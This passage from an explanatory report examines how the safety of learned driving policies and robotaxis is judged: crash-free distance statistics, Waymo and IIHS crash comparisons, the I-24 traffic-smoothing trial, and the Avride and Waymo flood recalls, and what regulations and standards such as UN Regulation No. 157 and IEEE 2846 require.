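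| Recorded traffic | trained together | 0 of 100 | 11.5 m | 7.1 m/s |
| Recorded traffic | trained alone | 3.6 of 100 | 10.5 m | 6.8 m/s |
| Recorded traffic | human driver | 0 of 100 | 9.5 m | 7.9 m/s |

The policy trained with others had no collisions when the other vehicles reacted. When they held their speed regardless, it collided in about 3% of merges, even though it was barely moving on average. The policy trained alone collided just as often, so training together didn't help in this case. The difference in collision rates between reactive and unreactive traffic gives a rough measure of how much a policy depends on others to make room, and only a test with both kinds of traffic would show it.

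The recordings come from the I-80 motorway in the United States. Yan and Liu replaced a human driver with the learned policy, starting from the same position and speed. The policy trained with others kept slightly larger distances than the humans and drove much more smoothly, with a jerk of 0.7 m/s³ compared with 2.6. It also drove about 10% more slowly. The policy trained alone had 18 collisions over the five training runs. Yan and Liu don't say how many occurred in each run, so a single bad run could account for all of them.

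Recorded traffic has real gaps and speeds, but recorded drivers can't respond to a car that wasn't there. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses replayed vehicles in training to make the traffic less reactive. This lack of response can make a test too hard, because a replayed car drives into a merging vehicle that a real driver would have braked for. It can also make the test too easy. If a driver on I-80 slowed down to let the original car in, that gap is still in the recording, and the policy can use it without getting anyone to yield.

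The comparison with humans is also weak because the recorded drivers completed all 100 merges. Their zero collisions reflect which recordings were chosen, not how often people crash when merging. Zero collisions in 100 merges is also consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, which is far too high for a road.

Only one car in the recorded traffic followed the learned policy, so the test doesn't cover several connected vehicles that merge together and share a joint constraint. Replacing several neighbouring drivers with the policy would allow such a test, but the more drivers the engineer replaces, the less the remaining recorded cars fit the traffic around them.

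## Judging safety on real roads

A road test without a crash rules out only crash rates high enough to have made a crash likely over the distance driven. After a short test, the true rate could still be far worse than the average human driver's. Robotaxis have now driven far enough for a meaningful comparison with people, but the largest road trial of learned policies for smoothing traffic lasted only five mornings.

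### How far a car must drive without a crash

If vehicles crash independently at a rate of $r$ per kilometre, the probability of driving $n$ kilometres without a crash is $e^{-rn}$. At 95% confidence, we can rule out any rate that makes this probability less than 5%. The highest rate that remains possible is given by

$$
e^{-rn}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.
$$

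The filtered policies that replaced human drivers in the roundabout replay covered 115 km without a collision. By the rule of three, this supports a rate below 3/115 per kilometre, or fewer than one collision per 38 km. A collision between two of these vehicles would involve both, so an individual vehicle could still crash as often as once every 19 km.

Crash statistics can count crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, which is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. For the United States in 2022, Waymo cites a peer-reviewed count by Scanlon and colleagues of 5.9 million police-reported crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is one crash per 870,000 km, or one crashed vehicle per 490,000 km. A developer that records every crash involving its own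 vehicles should use the second figure for comparison.

Police reports leave out most minor contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives the damage threshold for a police-reported crash as $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. It also cites an estimate that drivers fail to report more than half of all crashes. A simulator records every contact, so comparing its collisions directly with police reports makes the driving policy look worse than it is.

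The table lists how far a fleet would have to drive without a crash to show, at 95% confidence, that its vehicles crash less often than human-driven ones. The last three rows use the IIHS figures for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways.

| Human benchmark | Distance per crashed vehicle | Crash-free distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported, whole US, 2022 | 490,000 km | 1.5 million km |
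| Police-reported, four urban areas | 400,000 km | 1.2 million km |
| With an injury, four urban areas | 1.1 million km | 3.2 million km |
| With a death, four urban areas | 73 million km | 220 million km |

The 115 km replay would have to be about 13,000 times as long to reach the distance in the first row. Even a policy that crashes half as often as people has only a 22% chance of driving that distance, 1.5 million km, without a crash, and one that crashes a tenth as often has a 74% chance. A single crash isn't conclusive, but it raises the distance needed from 3 to 4.7 times the average distance people drive per crash.

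Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. At the rate in the last row, human drivers would have about 55 fatal crashes over 4 billion km, and a policy 20% safer would have about 44. Over a much shorter distance, chance could easily explain the difference. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) cites an estimate by Kalra and Paddock that proving an automated system safe would take billions of kilometres of road testing.

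The calculation also assumes that the crash rate stays constant. A software update can change it, so kilometres driven with the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. The rate can also change with the weather and, as the simulated merging tests showed, with the surrounding traffic.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The road test closest to the joint constraints discussed earlier was on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, in November 2022. Researchers put learned speed controllers on 100 cars to smooth stop-and-go waves, the dips in speed that grow as they pass from one driver to the next. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes the test as the largest of automated vehicles for this purpose in the field. The cars drove during the morning rush hour on five days, according to *Control of multi-agent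 systems* (2023).

Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe one kind of policy that chooses the car's acceleration and another that works through its adaptive cruise control. They trained the policies in a single-lane simulator, where the leading vehicle replayed speeds recorded on Interstate 24. A controlled car followed it, with 24 simulated human drivers behind. The researchers set the human driver model so that traffic waves would grow, which let them measure how much the controlled car helped the drivers behind it.

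The real cars did not communicate with one another. A central server sent them target speeds, which it calculated from traffic data averaged over all lanes and stretches of road typically 500 to 800 m long. The data arrived about three minutes late, enough time for a car at 60 km/h to travel 3 km. Such data can help a car slow down early for a jam but not keep a safe gap.

The learning problem had a reward but no separate cost or cost limit, so other safeguards had to maintain the gaps between individual cars. Adaptive cruise control keeps a distance from the car ahead regardless of the settings a learned policy gives it. The automation controlled only speed, and a human driver steered and supervised. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a similar division in 2016, with learned goals and conventional safety constraints. The trial therefore provides evidence that a learned policy can work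 toward a joint aim on a real road, but little evidence about whether it could keep the cars safe by itself.

The researchers measured traffic flow and energy use. According to *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), the road has 276 cameras along 4.2 miles, and software turns their video into a path for each vehicle. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley team's own account, gives energy savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars. Jang and colleagues' figures for the deployed controller in a simulated bottleneck correspond to 3% better fuel economy and 15% more traffic getting through. The lower simulated saving doesn't contradict the road result, because the conditions were different.

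Smoother traffic should mean less hard braking, which may prevent crashes, but five mornings of driving are far too few to show it. If each of the 100 cars had driven 100 km every morning, they would have covered 50,000 km in total. Even with no crashes, that distance would only support an upper limit of one crash per 17,000 km, which is about 30 times the human rate of police-reported crashes.

In two later field studies, several agents on the same road used learned policies to set variable speed limits rather than drive cars. Like the regional metering agents in the SafeDiSTL experiment, they influence traffic without controlling the gaps between vehicles. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* also describes an earlier test of learned driving policies on a small-scale model road. Policies trained with random noise in their observations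 and actions got through a roundabout 5% faster than policies trained without it. Such noise prepares a policy for differences between the simulator and the real vehicle, but a model road is not demanding enough to test crash safety.

### Waymo's crash record

Robotaxis provide much more data. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving on surface streets in the same areas. The table gives the number of crashed vehicles per million miles.

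| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These figures count crashes regardless of who caused them. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 based on the benchmark. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. A careful policy can avoid hitting the car in front, but it has less control over being hit from behind.

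Which crashes are counted matters because Waymo has to report much smaller incidents than human drivers usually do. In 41% of its reported crashes with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

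Teoh and colleagues made an independent comparison with a different method. They read the federal reports on 977 incidents involving highly automated vehicles from several companies and kept only the crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They classed 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars as reportable, including doubtful cases, in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

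Both comparisons show that Waymo's cars crash less often, but by different amounts. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Adjusting for unreported crashes explains a factor of only about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the busier streets its cars use. Against these benchmarks, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco by Waymo's count and 76% fewer by the IIHS count, although the two studies also cover different periods and count injuries differently.

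The IIHS results varied by city. Waymo's rate for all police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on only two Waymo crashes. The rate for crashes involving cyclists was 19% higher across all four cities, but there were only three such crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% lower to more than three times the human rate. Waymo's newer data includes nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

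Teoh and colleagues list several reasons for caution. They had to judge crashes from short, often censored descriptions. Nobody was in the car in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, which lowers the number of people who could be hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a vehicle that crashes less often than average is not necessarily safe. They also stress that the results may not hold for other companies or for cities that Waymo enters later. Quartz (2026) reports a similar concern from analysts, who note that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance.

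The IIHS sample is still too small for a firm conclusion about fatal crashes. At the human rate, a fleet would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

Crash rates also leave out harm that involves no crash, such as the delay to the ambulance during the San Francisco blackout. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough, and doesn't treat the crash-rate comparison as proof. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

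### Avride's lane changes

Crash reports for Avride, a smaller robotaxi company, led the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to open an inquiry on 6 May 2026. Avride and Waymo do not publish the costs or limits they use in training, if they use any, so their cases do not show that a cost limit failed. But NHTSA's documents describe the dangerous behaviour in enough detail to check which costs would have registered it.

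The opening notice, NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), covers 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, with one alleged minor injury. The videos showed cars changing lanes into other vehicles or into their path. Some cars failed to slow for vehicles ahead or entering their lane, and others hit objects that stuck out into the road. All the cars had a human operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA wrote that the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

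Most single-vehicle costs would have reflected these dangers. Changing lanes into a neighbouring car reduces clearance to zero, and RSS requires cars to keep a safe distance sideways as well as ahead. A time to collision measured only along the car's own lane would not include the neighbour until the cars were about to touch. A clearance cost in Avride's training might not have prevented the crashes if the limit was too loose, the software wrongly predicted where the other car would go, or the policy had rarely been trained on the situation.

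Avoiding one vehicle can endanger another. Jones's KERA News article, *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, describes a Dallas crash in which an Avride taxi moved into a van while avoiding a truck. A cost based only on the nearest vehicle, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' study, could reward moving away from the truck until the van became the nearest. A separate clearance constraint for each pair of vehicles would account for both dangers from the start.

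Avride filed a recall of 223 driving systems on 19 August. The company states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that its software could start to merge or otherwise move sideways without yielding to a vehicle in the next lane or keeping an adequate safety margin from it. Avride attributes this to "scenario-dependent constraints" under which the software may make inaccurate sideways moves with high confidence. That description is too vague to tell whether the fault lay in a learned policy, a prediction or a hand-written rule.

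Avride's fix is similar to the masking filters described earlier. The updated software limits sideways moves, restricts which lanes the car may enter, and blocks a lane change when it identifies a potential conflict. Like any filter, it helps only if the software predicts the conflict. Avride also began adding a warning for the operator, and 60% of the fleet had it by 8 August.

Avride had finished installing the lane-change updates by 27 April, before NHTSA opened the inquiry, so the August recall formally reported a problem that the company said it had already fixed. NHTSA's notice also covers crashes with stopped vehicles and stationary objects, which the recall's description of the defect does not mention. Avride's report refers to 21 incidents and the notice to 16 crashes, and the company doesn't explain the difference.

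Neither document gives the distance the cars had driven, so readers cannot calculate a crash rate. But if each of the 223 cars drove 100 km a day, the fleet would need only 66 days to cover the 1.5 million km required for a comparison with police-reported crashes.

Human supervision did not prevent the crashes. According to the recall report, the sideways moves could begin too suddenly for the operator to correct them. If a car moves sideways at 1 m/s towards a vehicle 1 m away, the operator has one second to notice and steer back. Jones reports that only one of the crash reports described an operator trying to intervene. Operators can keep a supervised trial crash-free by intervening in time, but they may not prevent every crash.

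### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down but kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems for a defect that NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes as slowing but not stopping for a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road. Every cost based on the distance between vehicles, time to collision or RSS following distance would have stayed at zero, because the danger involved no other vehicle. A limit on speed would have shown an improvement as the car slowed, even though it was still driving into the water.

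An engineer could write a cost for this hazard. If the software estimates a 20% chance that the water is too deep, and losing control in it has a cost of 10, then driving in has an expected cost of 2. But the traffic state must include the water and an estimate of its depth, and the training simulator must contain floods. The engineer also has to decide what counts as safe once the car has stopped, since waiting in a live lane is dangerous too.

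Waymo's interim remedy did not address these questions. While it worked on a final remedy, the company used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict when and where its cars could operate. These restrictions reduce how often the cars encounter floods but don't make them better at handling one. While the restrictions are in place, the measured crash rate could improve only because the cars encounter fewer floods.

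The flood also shows a weakness of judging safety by kilometres driven. Very little of Waymo's large total involves driving towards deep water, so a good average rate is almost no evidence of safety in that situation. Cars with the same software are likely to share the fault, and Waymo estimates in the recall report that all 3,791 systems have it. If several of them reached flooded roads during the same storm, their failures would not be independent.

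According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo issued another recall because its cars could enter motorway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo said the cars inappropriately gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A separate cost for entering a closed area would help only if the car recognised the area as closed. Even then, the engineer would have to decide whether entering the zone was worse than the hazard on the open road. Unlike rulebooks, separate cost limits do not specify that choice.

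### What regulators and standards ask for

US federal rules don't set a collision rate or a cost limit that a driving policy must meet. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply with the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can examine that claim afterwards. Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no pedals or steering wheel, into commercial service on 3 September 2026, and the agency opened an inquiry the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) covers the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply, which an average cost from training would not show.

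NHTSA is also changing how it handles vehicles that can't meet existing standards. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) requests comments on guidance for exemptions that would let companies deploy automated vehicles commercially.

Elsewhere, regulators have tried to describe good driving more directly. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads. It prohibits an active system from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its guidance uses a simplified model of a competent human driver to help decide which collisions are preventable.

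An engineer can define a cost using the same idea. Suppose the model driver takes 1 s to react and brakes at 7 m/s², and another car cuts in 5 m/s slower than the vehicle behind. The model driver needs a gap of about 6.8 m to avoid a crash. A collision after a cut-in at 10 m would have a cost of 1, and a collision after a cut-in at 4 m would have a cost of 0. This does not penalize the policy for crashes the model driver could not avoid, but the engineer still has to decide which cut-ins are foreseeable.

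A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring after deployment. Evidence that a system stays within a cost limit could be part of the safety case, but it can't show that the company investigates near misses or stops its fleet when it discovers a fault.

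Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver. For example, if drunk and distracted driving caused a third of all crashes but added little to the total distance driven, careful drivers would travel about 735,000 km per police-reported crash, compared with 490,000 km for all drivers.

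The real figure is harder to calculate. Waymo tests its system's reactions against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but says it can't give a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how far they drive. A cost can penalise lapses that a careful driver would avoid, such as a short gap or a late response. It is much harder to write a cost for the judgement that makes a driver slow down because a child near the road seems distracted.

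IEEE 2846, a technical standard published in 2022, comes closest to the formulas in a safety cost. It lists the assumptions about other road users that developers have to consider in their safety models, such as how hard the car in front may brake, but it doesn't set the values. Either 8 or 6 m/s² would address the assumption about the front car's braking, but the lower value shortens the RSS following distance in the earlier two-car scene from 29 m to 26 m.

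| Requirement | What a cost can express | What the cost leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Collisions that a model driver would have avoided | Which events are foreseeable |
| Draft UN regulation | Test results for the safety case | Whether the company manages safety well |
| Britain's careful and competent driver | Particular lapses, such as short gaps | Judgement in unfamiliar situations |
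| IEEE 2846 | Assumed limits on braking, acceleration and response time | The right values, and behaviour beyond them |

These requirements mostly concern one vehicle or one company. The British Act also covers traffic as a whole, requiring safety principles framed so that automated vehicles make the country's roads safer than they would otherwise be. Vehicles that crash less often per kilometre could still fail to achieve this if they add a lot of driving. Teoh and colleagues raise a similar concern about robotaxis increasing traffic. If robotaxis crashed 20% less often per kilometre than the cars they replaced but drove 50% further, partly without passengers, they would have 20% more crashes in total.
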